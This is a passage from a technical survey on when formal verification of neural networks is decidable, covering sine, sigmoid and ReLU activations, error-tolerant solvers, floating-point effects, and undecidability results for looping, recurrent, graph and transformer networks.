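| Square | no | yes | decidable | decidable |
| NLReLU | no | yes | decidable if SC | decidable if SC |
| Floor | yes | no | decidable | decidable |
| Sine | only as multiples of π | no | decidable if SC | decidable if SC |
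| Sine with sigmoid | only as multiples of π | no | open | decidable if SC |
| Sine with floor | yes | yes | undecidable | decidable if SC |
| Sine with square | yes | yes | undecidable | decidable if SC |
| x · cos x | yes | yes | undecidable | decidable if SC |

For unbounded inputs, verification is undecidable in exactly the rows with "yes" in both of the first two columns. It is decidable for floor because the splitting argument works with whole numbers and remainders between 0 and 1. Hieronymi and Tychonievich credit Weispfenning and Miller with independently proving that this language is decidable with any mixture of quantifiers. On a bounded range, floor has finitely many straight pieces, so splitting the problem into linear programs is enough.

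### Where sine occurs in real networks

A sinusoidal representation network (SIREN) stores an image, a sound or a three-dimensional shape as a function from coordinates to values. Each hidden neuron computes the sine of its weighted sum, usually scaled by a factor such as 30, and the last layer is linear. SIRENs therefore belong in the sine row, and their input coordinates normally lie in a fixed box. With several hidden layers, the formulas contain sines of sines, and the known algorithms for such formulas rely on Schanuel's conjecture.

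Some networks use Fourier features, which replace each input coordinate x with several values sin(2πbx) and cos(2πbx) for fixed frequencies b, and pass these to an ordinary ReLU network. If the frequencies are rational and each coordinate ranges over an interval with rational endpoints, verification is decidable without assuming any conjecture. Let D be a common denominator of the frequencies and φ = 2πx/D. All the features are polynomials in sin φ and cos φ. As x ranges over its interval, the point (cos φ, sin φ) traces an arc of the unit circle, or the full circle if the interval is long enough. The arc's endpoints are at angles that are rational multiples of π, so their coordinates are algebraic and Tarski's method can handle the whole query.

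This argument requires x to enter the network only through the features. If the network also receives x itself, or if a condition relates x to an output, the splitting argument still works, with the features' common period as the unit. Adding neurons that apply sin x directly to an unbounded coordinate would make the problem undecidable, because it would introduce a second period that has no common multiple with the first.

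**Snake**, the activation function x + sin²(ax)/a, suits data with a periodic pattern and a trend. Since sin²(ax) equals (1 − cos 2ax)/2, Snake is a linear term plus a shifted cosine and needs no multiplication of variables, despite the square. If a is rational, the table's results for sine also apply to Snake. Training may give each neuron its own a, but computers store these values as rational numbers, so the cosines still share a period.

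A gated layer multiplies one computed value by another, often a sigmoid output between 0 and 1. It can express unbounded multiplication even when one factor is bounded. If the same gate value s multiplies two positive numbers n and w, and the query requires s · n = 1 and s · w = m, then s = 1/n and w = m · n. Verification is therefore undecidable when gated layers receive unbounded values from the same inputs as sine neurons. Without sine, sigmoid gates can be expressed in the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation, which is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

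An attention layer scores each key vector by multiplying its coordinates by the matching coordinates of a query vector and adding the products. It then turns the scores into weights with the exponential function. For the query vector (u, w) and the keys (v, 0) and (0, p), the scores are u · v and w · p, so the two weights are equal exactly when u · v = w · p. The sine-and-square network uses this same condition to multiply whole numbers. Verification is therefore also undecidable for networks that combine attention with sine neurons on unbounded inputs. However, most transformers normalise the values before each attention layer, which keeps them in a fixed range.

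Many language models use rotary position codes, which rotate pairs of coordinates in the query and key vectors by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. Once the positions are fixed, the sines and cosines in the rotation are constants, such as sin 1 and cos 1. No variable appears inside a sine, so the zeros of sine can't be used to represent the whole numbers. The same is true of the older position codes that add sines and cosines of the position to each token's vector.

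These constants still affect exact comparisons because most of them are transcendental. The usual frequencies are fractional powers of 10,000, which are algebraic, so the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem determines all polynomial relations between the constants. If the network's other operations are polynomial or piecewise linear, we can therefore treat the constants as unknowns and apply Tarski's method, as with sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

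The exponentials in attention make the problem harder, because even if every token is fixed, comparing two output scores means finding the sign of a number built from nested exponentials and sines. Richardson later developed a procedure that tests whether such a number is zero, as Karimov and colleagues describe. It never gives a wrong answer, and it always halts if Schanuel's conjecture holds.

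## Error tolerance, numerical verifiers and finite precision

When inputs are bounded, Schanuel's conjecture matters only for ties, where an output might equal a threshold exactly. Many practical solvers don't give exact answers near the threshold, so they don't have to decide ties. They can therefore handle sine, sigmoid and products of variables in the same way, and the proof that they halt doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture.

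### Decisions up to δ

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define what such a solver can guarantee. The user supplies an existential sentence whose variables all have bounded ranges, together with a small positive number δ. The solver returns one of two answers:

- **unsat:** the sentence is false.
- **δ-sat:** the sentence is true once we loosen its conditions by δ.

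We loosen a sentence by writing every condition as an equation f = 0 and then replacing each equation with |f| ≤ δ. An inequality g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, where v ≥ 0 is a new variable, so its loosened form is equivalent to g ≥ −δ.

If a sentence is false but its loosened form is true, both of the solver's possible answers are correct, and it may return either.

In verification, "unsat" proves that the real-valued network is safe, while "δ-sat" means that the network is either unsafe or within δ of being unsafe. Gao and colleagues argue that a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. For networks, however, the effect of δ depends on how we write the query. If the formula has one line per neuron, every line may be off by δ. An error of δ in an early neuron grows to 1,000δ at the output if it passes through three layers that each multiply it by 10. If we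 instead substitute all the neurons into one expression for the output, δ applies only to the output.

### Why an algorithm exists

The proof checks a finite grid of points. On a bounded box, any function that a program can compute to any required accuracy has a computable step size for every tolerance: if two inputs differ by less than the step, the values differ by less than the tolerance. For sine, the step can equal the tolerance, because the slope never exceeds 1. For eˣ between 0 and 3, the slope is at most about 20.1, so a step 21 times smaller than the tolerance is enough. For a single equation f = 0, the algorithm works as follows:

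1. Choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point.
2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, answer "δ-sat". The true value at that point is smaller than 5δ/8.
4. Otherwise answer "unsat". The true values at the grid points are all at least 3δ/8 in size, so f is larger than δ/8 in size throughout the box and has no zero there.

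The bounds on the variables keep the grid finite. Without them, a tolerance is not enough, as the gap in Richardson's theorem shows.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, extend the result to mixed quantifiers by turning each sentence into a number. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum. "There exists x" becomes the maximum over the range of x, and "for all x" the minimum. The sentence is true if the number is positive and false if it is negative, so the tolerance matters only when the number is close to 0.

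The same paper raises the question of whether exact answers are undecidable for bounded existential sentences with addition, multiplication and sine, and describes this as plausible. However, by the theorem on bounded inputs, a proof of undecidability would refute Schanuel's conjecture. For sine on bounded inputs, allowing an error tolerance therefore removes the need to assume the conjecture, but no one has proved the exact problem undecidable.

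For less regular activation functions, the tolerance makes a bigger difference. Let g(n) be 2⁻ᵏ if the n-th computer program halts after k steps and 0 if it never halts, and join these points with straight lines. A program can compute g to any accuracy by running the n-th program for a limited number of steps. But deciding whether g(n) > 0 is the halting problem, so exact verification is undecidable even for a single neuron with one permitted input. Gao and colleagues describe a function of this kind.

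### Enclose, prune and split

A grid has too many points for practical use, so solvers work with whole boxes of inputs. The method that Gao and colleagues analyse, interval constraint propagation, repeats the following steps:

1. **Enclose.** Compute an interval that contains every value of f on the current box.
2. **Prune.** Discard any part of the box where this interval does not contain 0.
3. **Split.** If the remaining box is wider than a fixed limit ε, cut it in two and treat both parts in the same way.
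4. **Stop.** If a box narrower than ε survives the pruning, answer "δ-sat". If no boxes are left, answer "unsat".

For example, a solver might search for solutions to x − y² = 0 with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. When y is between 2 and 4, y² is between 4 and 16, so x − y² is between −15 and −2 and can't equal 0. The solver can therefore discard the upper half of y's range without splitting it further.

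The method always halts because each split shortens one side of the box by at least a fixed factor, so after finitely many splits every box is either narrower than ε or discarded. This argument depends only on the sizes of the boxes, so it holds for both sine and the exponential. The two functions differ only in how the solver bounds their values on an interval. The exponential is increasing, so its values at the two endpoints are enough. For sine, the solver must also check whether a peak or trough lies between them.

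Gao and colleagues require that pruning never enlarge a box, never discard a solution, and never leave a box on which the enclosure excludes 0. The enclosures must also become narrow as the boxes shrink, which these three requirements do not ensure. For a function with values between −100 and 100, a solver could meet all three by always using [−100, 100] as its enclosure, and it would answer "δ-sat" every time. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2018) includes the missing condition in its definition of a computable function. Ordinary interval arithmetic meets this condition if the endpoints can have as many digits as necessary.

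### The sigmoid version of T

With sigmoid neurons, the network T(x) = σ(2x − 1) + σ(1 − 2x) always outputs 1, so the answer to "can the output exceed 1?" is no. The loosened question is, in effect, whether the output can reach 1 − δ, and the answer is yes for every positive δ.

On the box from x = 0.25 to x = 0.26, the first neuron lies between 0.3775 and 0.3823 and the second between 0.6177 and 0.6225. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent and adds these ranges, so it bounds the sum between 0.9952 and 1.0048. Smaller boxes do not help, just as extra decimal places did not, so the solver can never discard a box and returns "δ-sat" however small δ is. "Unsat" would also be correct, but this method cannot produce it.

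The difficulty disappears if we raise the threshold to 1.01. When we cut the input range into 32 equal pieces, every enclosure still extends above 1.01, but with 64 pieces none does. At this threshold, "unsat" is the only correct answer for any δ below 0.01.

*Generate and Verify* (2020) applies dReal, a solver built on this theory, to networks that process images. It describes rerunning dReal with a smaller δ when the result is inconclusive, and warns that this may never give a definite answer. The paper attributes the problem to undecidability, but the example of T shows that it can also occur for a single question that one line of algebra settles.

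### Algorithms that halt only on robust instances

Another approach keeps the original question but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm halts. Franek and colleagues call a class of sentences quasi-decidable if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and halts on every robust sentence in the class. A sentence is robust if its truth value stays the same under all sufficiently small changes to the functions in it.

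For example, "sin x = 0 for some x between −1 and 1" is robustly true, because sine changes sign in this range and a slightly different function would still cross 0. The sentence "sin x = 1 for some x between 1 and 2" is true but not robust. Sine reaches 1 at π/2 but never exceeds it, so replacing 1 with 1.001 makes the sentence false.

The algorithm uses a check that always halts and returns "true", "false" or "undetermined". If the result is undetermined, the algorithm halves the width of the boxes and runs the check again. The check uses interval enclosures to refute a sentence. It looks for a change of sign to prove that an equation in one variable has a solution. For several equations in equally many variables, it computes the topological degree, a whole number that generalises the change of sign. If the degree is not 0, the system has a solution.

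| Question about the sigmoid version of T | True answer | δ-decision with interval enclosures | Quasi-decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the output exceed 1.01? | no | "unsat" for δ below 0.01 | "false" |
| Can the output exceed 0.99? | yes | "δ-sat" | "true" |
| Can the output exceed 1? | no | "δ-sat" for every δ | never halts |

In the middle row, "δ-sat" alone does not prove that a counterexample exists. A solver can confirm a counterexample by computing the output to enough digits at a point in the surviving box.

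The theorem of Franek and colleagues covers any number of inequalities over a bounded box, so it applies to ordinary verification queries once we substitute the neurons into one expression for each output. It allows equations only if there are at least as many equations as unknowns under "there exists". Franek and colleagues prove that without this restriction, no quasi-decision procedure that accesses the functions only through interval enclosures can handle all such systems.

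Robustness depends on the wording of a sentence as well as its meaning. For example, "x − 1 = 0 for some x between 0 and 2" is robust, but it stops being robust if we write the equation twice, joined by "and", because a small change could affect the two copies differently and leave them without a common solution.

Gao and colleagues show that no algorithm can determine in general whether a query is robust before the tolerant method is run. They call a sentence δ-robust if loosening it by δ does not turn it from false to true, so every true sentence is robust. An algorithm that recognised robust sentences could reject all the others as false and decide the robust ones with the tolerant method. It would then decide the exact problem, which is undecidable in general.

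### How hard the tolerant problem is

A tolerance also lowers the complexity. Gao and colleagues prove that the δ-decision problem is NP-complete for sentences with addition, multiplication, the exponential and sine. The certificate is a grid point, since a program can evaluate the conditions there to the required accuracy.

This result assumes fixed bounds on the variables and a fixed limit on how deeply the functions are nested. Without the limit on nesting, the values can become too long to write down in polynomial time, as they do in a long chain of square neurons. Since every layer adds a level of nesting, the result does not directly cover networks of arbitrary depth.

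Results specific to networks do cover them if the activation function is Lipschitz, meaning its slope has an upper limit. Each layer then magnifies an input error by at most a known factor, so an input with polynomially many digits is accurate enough. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that approximating the highest or lowest output of such a network is NP-complete, and reduce verification with arbitrary linear conditions to this problem.

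To see why such a reduction is possible, suppose that the condition is "y lies between 0.5 and 0.75". It holds exactly when

min(y − 0.5, 0.75 − y) ≥ 0.

ReLU neurons can compute this minimum, because min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v). Conditions joined by "or" lead to a maximum in the same way. After these extra layers, the network has a single output, and the query is whether its highest value is at least 0, or at least −ε in the version with a tolerance.

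Bournez and colleagues prove that verification with a margin of error remains NP-complete even for networks with at most six neurons per layer. In their version, the algorithm must answer "yes" if some permitted input brings the output within δ of the bad region, and "no" if every permitted input keeps it more than 2δ away. It may assume that one of these cases holds.

For example, we can ask whether the sigmoid version of T, which always outputs 1, can output 0.99 or less. Its output is 0.01 away from the bad region. The required answer is "no" if δ is below 0.005 and "yes" if δ is at least 0.01. For values of δ in between, an algorithm may give any answer.

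The theorem requires three properties of the activation function:

- It is continuous and not a polynomial.
- At some point it has a continuous derivative that is not 0.
- A program can compute it in polynomial time, along with an upper limit on its slope for any bounded interval.

Sine and x · cos x have all three properties. With bounded inputs and a built-in margin, verifying networks that use them is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying networks that use sigmoid, tanh or ReLU. The square function lacks the first property.

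### Linear bounds on sine

The fastest verifiers bound the output of a sine neuron between straight lines, as they do for ReLU neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* constructs such lines for sine on any input interval.

The method first tries the chord, the line through the two endpoints of the curve. If the chord stays on one side of the curve, it is a valid bound on that side. Otherwise the method uses tangents. For a lower bound, it shifts the argument by multiples of 2π and searches for two tangents that touch the curve near a trough, one through the left endpoint and one through the right. All suitable tangents between these two are also valid lower bounds, including the horizontal line at −1, and the verifier can choose whichever gives the tightest bound on the final output. Upper bounds work the same way near a peak.

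In the sine version of T, both arguments range from −1 to 1. The chord crosses the curve at 0, so it gives neither bound. The tangent that passes through the left endpoint touches the curve at about 0.494 and gives

sin z ≤ 0.8806z + 0.0392.

We insert z = 2x − 1 and z = 1 − 2x and add the results. The x terms cancel, which leaves T(x) ≤ 0.0784. This proves the output cannot exceed 1. Constant bounds would have given only 2 · sin 1, or about 1.68, which is too weak to prove this.

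If the verifier splits the input range at x = 1/2, the bound improves to 0.06. More splits bring the bound closer to the true value of 0 but never reach it, because a straight line cannot exactly match a curved piece of sine. This method would therefore also run forever when checking whether the output can exceed 0.

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method from the same paper, chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds from the first pass. It looks for the split point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. Precomputing these points for sine took 112 seconds for arguments between −5 and 5.

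### Measured results

The paper tests GenBaB on networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, to see whether changing each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range can alter the label. The test set for each network contains 100 difficult instances, excluding those that simple linear bounds already prove safe and those for which an attack finds a counterexample. The time limit is 300 seconds per instance on one graphics card.

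| Network | Proved without splitting | With a simple splitting rule | With GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 200 neurons | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 neurons | 16 | 19 | 24 |

For the smallest sine network, a better choice of which neuron to split raised the number of proofs from 9 to 56, and the precomputed splitting points added another four. The remaining 40 instances have neither a proof nor a known counterexample. Without good splits, sine does much worse than sigmoid, but with GenBaB the two are close. This comparison is approximate because each network has its own set of difficult instances.

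Sine can also appear in the conditions of a query. A power-grid benchmark uses a network to plan the output of power plants and checks the plan against physical constraints that contain sine, products and squares. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 instances, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16.

General-purpose δ-solvers are much slower. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compares the δ-solver dReal with linear bound propagation on tanh networks. These networks compute barrier functions, which certify that a controller can keep a machine within a set of safe states.

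| Hidden layers | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 seconds | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 seconds | timeout |

The rows with equal layer sizes are for different machines. *SEEV* (2024) reports a similar gap for barrier functions with ReLU neurons. A specialised method took 2.5 and 3.3 seconds on two problems that took dReal more than three hours. Neither comparison includes sine networks.

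Splitting the input box is feasible for machines with a few state variables, but not for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore rely on tight bounds and on splitting neurons rather than the input box.

### Networks in fixed-width arithmetic

The networks discussed so far compute with real numbers. A deployed network represents each number with a fixed number of bits, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. Verifying the deployed program is decidable for every activation function, because an algorithm can run the program on each input.

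Testing every input is practical for a very small network. There are 1,065,353,217 single-precision numbers from 0 to 1, and a computer can test T on all of them. But an image with 784 pixels has 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10³⁷⁴, even if each pixel may only stay the same or change by one step up or down.

Quantised networks store weights and intermediate values as short integers, often with 8 bits, to save memory and energy. An activation function with an 8-bit input is a table with at most 256 entries, whether it was originally ReLU, sigmoid or sine. If the number of bits is fixed, verification is in NP, because an input that violates the specification is a short certificate that a program can check by running the network.

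The problem is harder if the number of bits is part of the question. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the conditions may refer to individual binary digits of the inputs and outputs. In this setting, a short query can specify numbers with exponentially many digits, so a bad input may be too long to serve as a certificate.

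A proof about real numbers does not automatically apply to the program. Consider a network with one ReLU neuron:

a = ReLU(x + 16,777,216), y = a − 16,777,216.

Suppose a network computes y by adding 16,777,216 to x, subtracting it again and applying ReLU. In real arithmetic, y equals x whenever x is not negative, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5 for every x between 0.6 and 1. But single-precision numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the program outputs 0 for every x in this range.

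The result also depends on the order of operations. If the program subtracted the large number from itself before adding x, it would return x. Different processors and libraries may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

A safety margin can close this gap. If rounding analysis shows that the program's output differs from the real-valued output by at most e, it is enough to prove that the real-valued output stays at least e below the threshold. The network above has no useful margin because its rounding error can be as large as x.

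The verifier's own arithmetic is a separate source of error. Interval solvers can round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval still contains all the real values. Even published results can be wrong. One earlier verifier reportedly proved 96 of 100 images robust for a nine-layer sigmoid network, but according to *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, attacks show that at most 92 are robust.

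### Sine in a program library

The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, requires addition, multiplication, division and square roots to return the representable number closest to the exact result. It only recommends this for functions such as sine and the exponential, so libraries can differ in the last digit.

This can determine the answer to a borderline query. If a library rounded sigmoid correctly in double precision, T would output exactly 1 for every input between 0 and 1. But if it returns both neurons' values one unit too high in the last binary place, their sum can round to 1.0000000000000002, which violates the property. A proof about the deployed network must therefore use either the library's actual code or a guaranteed bound on its error.

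A typical library computes sine by subtracting a multiple of π/2 from the argument to bring it close to 0, then evaluating a polynomial. The subtraction is difficult for large arguments because any error in the stored value of π grows with the multiple. Covering all double-precision numbers takes more than 1,000 binary digits of π. Fast versions of sine on graphics processors may be accurate only for small arguments.

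Even a perfect sine library cannot correct for the gaps between large floating-point numbers. From 67,108,864 upward, neighbouring single-precision numbers are at least 8 apart, more than a full period of sine. Near 5.549 billion, the input that the sine-and-square network needs for x² − 61y² = 1, the gap is 512, or more than 80 periods.

The construction behind that network fails in floating-point arithmetic even for small solutions. It requires an input p between 3 and 4 with sin p = 0. The only such number is π, which is irrational, so no floating-point number equals it. At the double-precision number closest to π, sine is about 1.22 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the library computes sine accurately, no input meets the exact condition, so the program is safe for every encoded equation, including those with whole-number solutions.

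## Loops, graphs and unknown weights: undecidability beyond the activation function

A query about a ReLU network splits into finitely many linear programs because each neuron runs once, the number of neurons is fixed and every weight is a known number. If a network runs in a loop, or reads graphs or texts of any size, there is no limit on how often its neurons run, and verification can become undecidable with ReLU alone. If the weights are unknown, the formula contains products of variables even when no neuron multiplies its inputs together.

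### A loop of ReLU neurons can run any program

A network that steers a machine receives the machine's state, chooses an action and then receives the new state. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) ask whether this loop, with a ReLU network, ever reaches a given set of target states from some state in a given start set. No algorithm can decide this, even if the machine's new state is simply the network's output.

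In the proof, the loop simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is 0, or jump to another instruction if a counter is 0. The halting problem is undecidable even for these machines.

Take a program with counters c and d:

- Line 0: add 1 to c.
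- Line 1: if c is 0, go to line 4.
- Line 2: subtract 1 from c.
- Line 3: if d is 0, go to line 1.
- Line 4: stop.

The network's state consists of the current line number p and the two counters. For each line k, ReLU neurons compute a switch

sₖ = ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2 · ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1),

which is 1 if p = k and 0 for every other whole number p. One pass through the network then computes

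- c′ = s₀ + ReLU(c − s₂),
- d′ = d,
- p′ = p + s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 2 · ReLU(s₁ − c) − 3 · ReLU(s₃ − d).

The term ReLU(s₁ − c) is 1 only if the machine is at line 1 and c is 0. In that case p rises by 3, which moves the machine to line 4. The last term sends the machine from line 3 back to line 1 in the same way. At line 4 all four switches are 0, so the state no longer changes.

If all three numbers start at 0, the pair (p, c) runs through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0), so the program stops after five passes. If line 2 added 1 instead of subtracting it, c would grow forever and p would never reach 4. Every two-counter program translates into a network this way, so an algorithm for the reachability problem would solve the halting problem.

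Schilling and Zimmermann need only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights for undecidability. There is a single start state, and the target is for one output to equal a given number. One wide hidden layer is enough if each pass computes one layer of the original network. Seven passes then replace one pass of the original, and a marker that cycles through seven positions ensures that the target counts only at the end of each round of seven.

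Because the start state is fixed, the only unknown is the number of passes. Allowing a small error in the target does not make the problem decidable either, because all values are whole numbers, so p either equals the target or misses it by at least 1. Fixed-width arithmetic restores decidability, since the loop then has finitely many states and an algorithm can run it until a state repeats.

With a single start state, the problem is semi-decidable because an algorithm can run the loop and wait for it to reach a target. An algorithm cannot try infinitely many start states one by one, but Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem remains semi-decidable if finite automata that read the digits of real numbers can describe the start states, the targets and the machine's behaviour. For each number of passes through the loop, an algorithm can then check all start states at once. Bollig's decision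 procedure for linear arithmetic uses the same kind of encoding. The condition covers machines that switch between finitely many linear rules, including models of adaptive cruise control.

### Loops with bounded values

Bounding the inputs makes sine networks easier to verify, but bounding the values in a network with loops does not help. Bournez and colleagues prove their undecidability result for networks of width 4 whose state values always stay between 0 and 1. Such a network can simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes bits on an unlimited tape, because the digits of a single real number can store a whole tape.

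Ordinary binary digits are unsuitable. The tapes 0111… and 1000… would both become the number 1/2, and the first bit jumps from 0 to 1 there, so no continuous function can read it. Bournez and colleagues therefore use base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1, an idea that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag. A number that begins with the digit 1 is then at most 1/2, and one that begins with 3 is at least 3/4. In the gap between them, a continuous function has room to rise from 0 to 1:

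b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3).

This gives the first bit b of the tape x. The expression 4x − 1 − 2b deletes that bit, and (x + 1 + 2b)/4 adds a bit b to the front. For example, the bits 0, 1, 1 are encoded as 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64. The formula gives b = 0, and deleting that bit leaves 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4.

The permitted inputs form a box, and most points in it contain the digits 0 or 2, so they do not encode a tape. The loop might reach the target from such a point by accident. The network cannot first convert every point into a valid code, because a continuous function from a box to the set of valid codes must be constant. Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth state value to record errors. It stays at 0 as long as the simulation reads valid digits, and rises permanently above 0 at the first invalid one. The query accepts only states in which this value is 0.

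The complexity depends on the limit on the number of passes:

| Number of passes | Verification of ReLU networks of width 4 |
|---|---|
| One | NP-complete |
| At most t, with t written as t strokes | NP-complete |
| At most t, with t written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

NEXP is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. The notation for t matters because complexity is measured relative to the length of the query, and 20 binary digits are enough to specify a million passes.

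One fixed network can simulate every Turing machine by simulating a universal machine, which reads the program from its tape. So no algorithm can answer all reachability queries about even this single network.

### Recurrent networks that read strings

A recurrent network reads a string one letter at a time and updates its state after each letter. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide whether some string makes the output of such a network exactly 1/2. The same is true for "at least 1/2" and "above 1/2". The state neurons apply ReLU and the output neuron applies sigmoid. The sigmoid does not cause the undecidability, because σ(v) = 1/2 means v = 0.

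The proof uses a puzzle known as Post's correspondence problem. Each letter stands for a pair of bit strings, for example:

| Letter | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The puzzle is to decide whether some text produces the same result in both columns. Here ACBC does, since both columns give 101110011. No algorithm can solve all such puzzles.

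A recurrent network can store the two results as fractions p₁ and p₂. To append a bit u to either result, it replaces that result's fraction p with (p + u)/2. The puzzle can be recoded so that every bit string begins with 1, and then the two fractions are equal exactly when the results are. Each letter has its own neurons, and a bias of −1 switches them off when the network reads a different letter. The output neuron computes σ(p₁ − p₂), which is 1/2 exactly when the text solves the puzzle.

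The state has to store fractions with any number of digits. If every state neuron could output only 0 or 1, the network would have finitely many states and the problem would be decidable.

### Graph networks can count and multiply

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule whose atoms are vertices and whose bonds are edges. Every vertex starts with a list of numbers that describes its type. In each layer, the network adds up the lists of each vertex's neighbours, combines the sum linearly with the vertex's own list and applies the activation function. Some networks also add up the lists of all vertices in the graph. The same weights work for graphs of every size, so a typical query is whether the network accepts at least one vertex of some finite graph.

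Sums over neighbours can count. If blue vertices carry the number 1 and all others 0, the sum is the number of blue neighbours. The edges provide multiplication, as Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, explains. Suppose a graph contains red, green and blue vertices and meets two conditions:

- Every red vertex has as many blue neighbours as there are green vertices in the whole graph.
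- Every blue vertex has exactly one red neighbour.

The number of blue vertices then equals the number of red ones times the number of green ones. For example, a graph with 2 red and 3 green vertices must have 6 blue ones.

The encoding of Hilbert's tenth problem breaks a polynomial equation into additions and multiplications and represents each unknown by the number of vertices of one colour. Each addition or multiplication gets its own copy of the colours, so that the edges for different products do not interfere, and the network checks that all copies of a colour have the same number of vertices. Some graph passes all the checks exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers.

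ReLU neurons can carry out these checks. For an integer d, the expression ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1) is 1 if d is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. If d is one count minus another, the expression tests whether the first count is larger. Further neurons combine the test results, and a final sum over all vertices counts the violations.

So the graph's vertices represent the whole numbers and its edges represent the products, which are the two things the earlier undecidability proofs needed. The activation function only has to compare counts. Even so, the choice between two piecewise-linear functions can affect decidability. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) compares ReLU with truncated ReLU, which also caps values at 1.

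| Each vertex adds up | Truncated ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| neighbours along outgoing edges | decidable | decidable |
| neighbours along edges in both directions | decidable | undecidable |
| neighbours along outgoing edges, and all vertices | decidable | undecidable |
| neighbours in both directions, and all vertices | undecidable | undecidable |

Benedikt and colleagues left one case open: graph neural networks with truncated ReLU, outgoing edges and sums over all vertices. Schwarzentruber cites a later proof that the corresponding logic is decidable and NEXP-complete.

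Truncation helps because it prevents a network from distinguishing large counts. Suppose a vertex has two neighbours, one with m green neighbours and the other with n blue ones. A ReLU network can test whether m = n by passing both counts on and comparing them. If a network uses truncated ReLU and sums only over neighbours, there is a threshold above which it cannot distinguish m = n from n = m + 1. For such networks, the decision problem is PSPACE-complete, and NP-complete if the number of layers is fixed.

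For ReLU networks that use edges in both directions, the problem is undecidable even without sums over all vertices, because one central vertex with edges to all the others can collect the totals. If information flows only along outgoing edges, a vertex receives no information about which other vertices point to it. Formulas of linear whole-number arithmetic can then describe all the values that a neuron may take, so the problem is decidable.

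If the query limits the number of vertices, there are only finitely many graphs to test.

### Transformers on texts of any length

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also apply the same weights to inputs of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. The transformers they consider are encoders, which read a text and return one answer, and have "hard" attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score.

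This problem is undecidable. The proof encodes the question of whether square tiles with coloured edges can fill rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on so that neighbouring edges match. A text lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer compares each tile with its neighbours in the same row and the next one. The position codes include the sums 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, which are the positions where the rows begin. The problem remains undecidable even if the transformer is limited to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length.

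Two restrictions make it decidable:

- **A length limit.** The problem is then NP-complete if the limit is written as strokes and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary.
- **A fixed number of bits.** Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is then decidable, but NEXP-hard if the position codes are arbitrary.

Deployed language models have a maximum text length and run in fixed-width arithmetic, so the undecidability result does not apply to them. The NEXP-hardness result matters more in practice because it rules out an efficient general method.

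Undecidability does not require the special position codes. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves a similar result for transformers that have no position codes and can therefore only count how often each token occurs. These transformers can test any polynomial condition on the counts, because an attention layer that weights all positions equally computes the proportion of each token, and the scores in the next layer can multiply these proportions.

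For example, a transformer could accept a text with x copies of the letter a and y copies of b exactly when x² = 2y² + 1. It would accept "aaabb", because 9 = 8 + 1. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers, which is undecidable in general.

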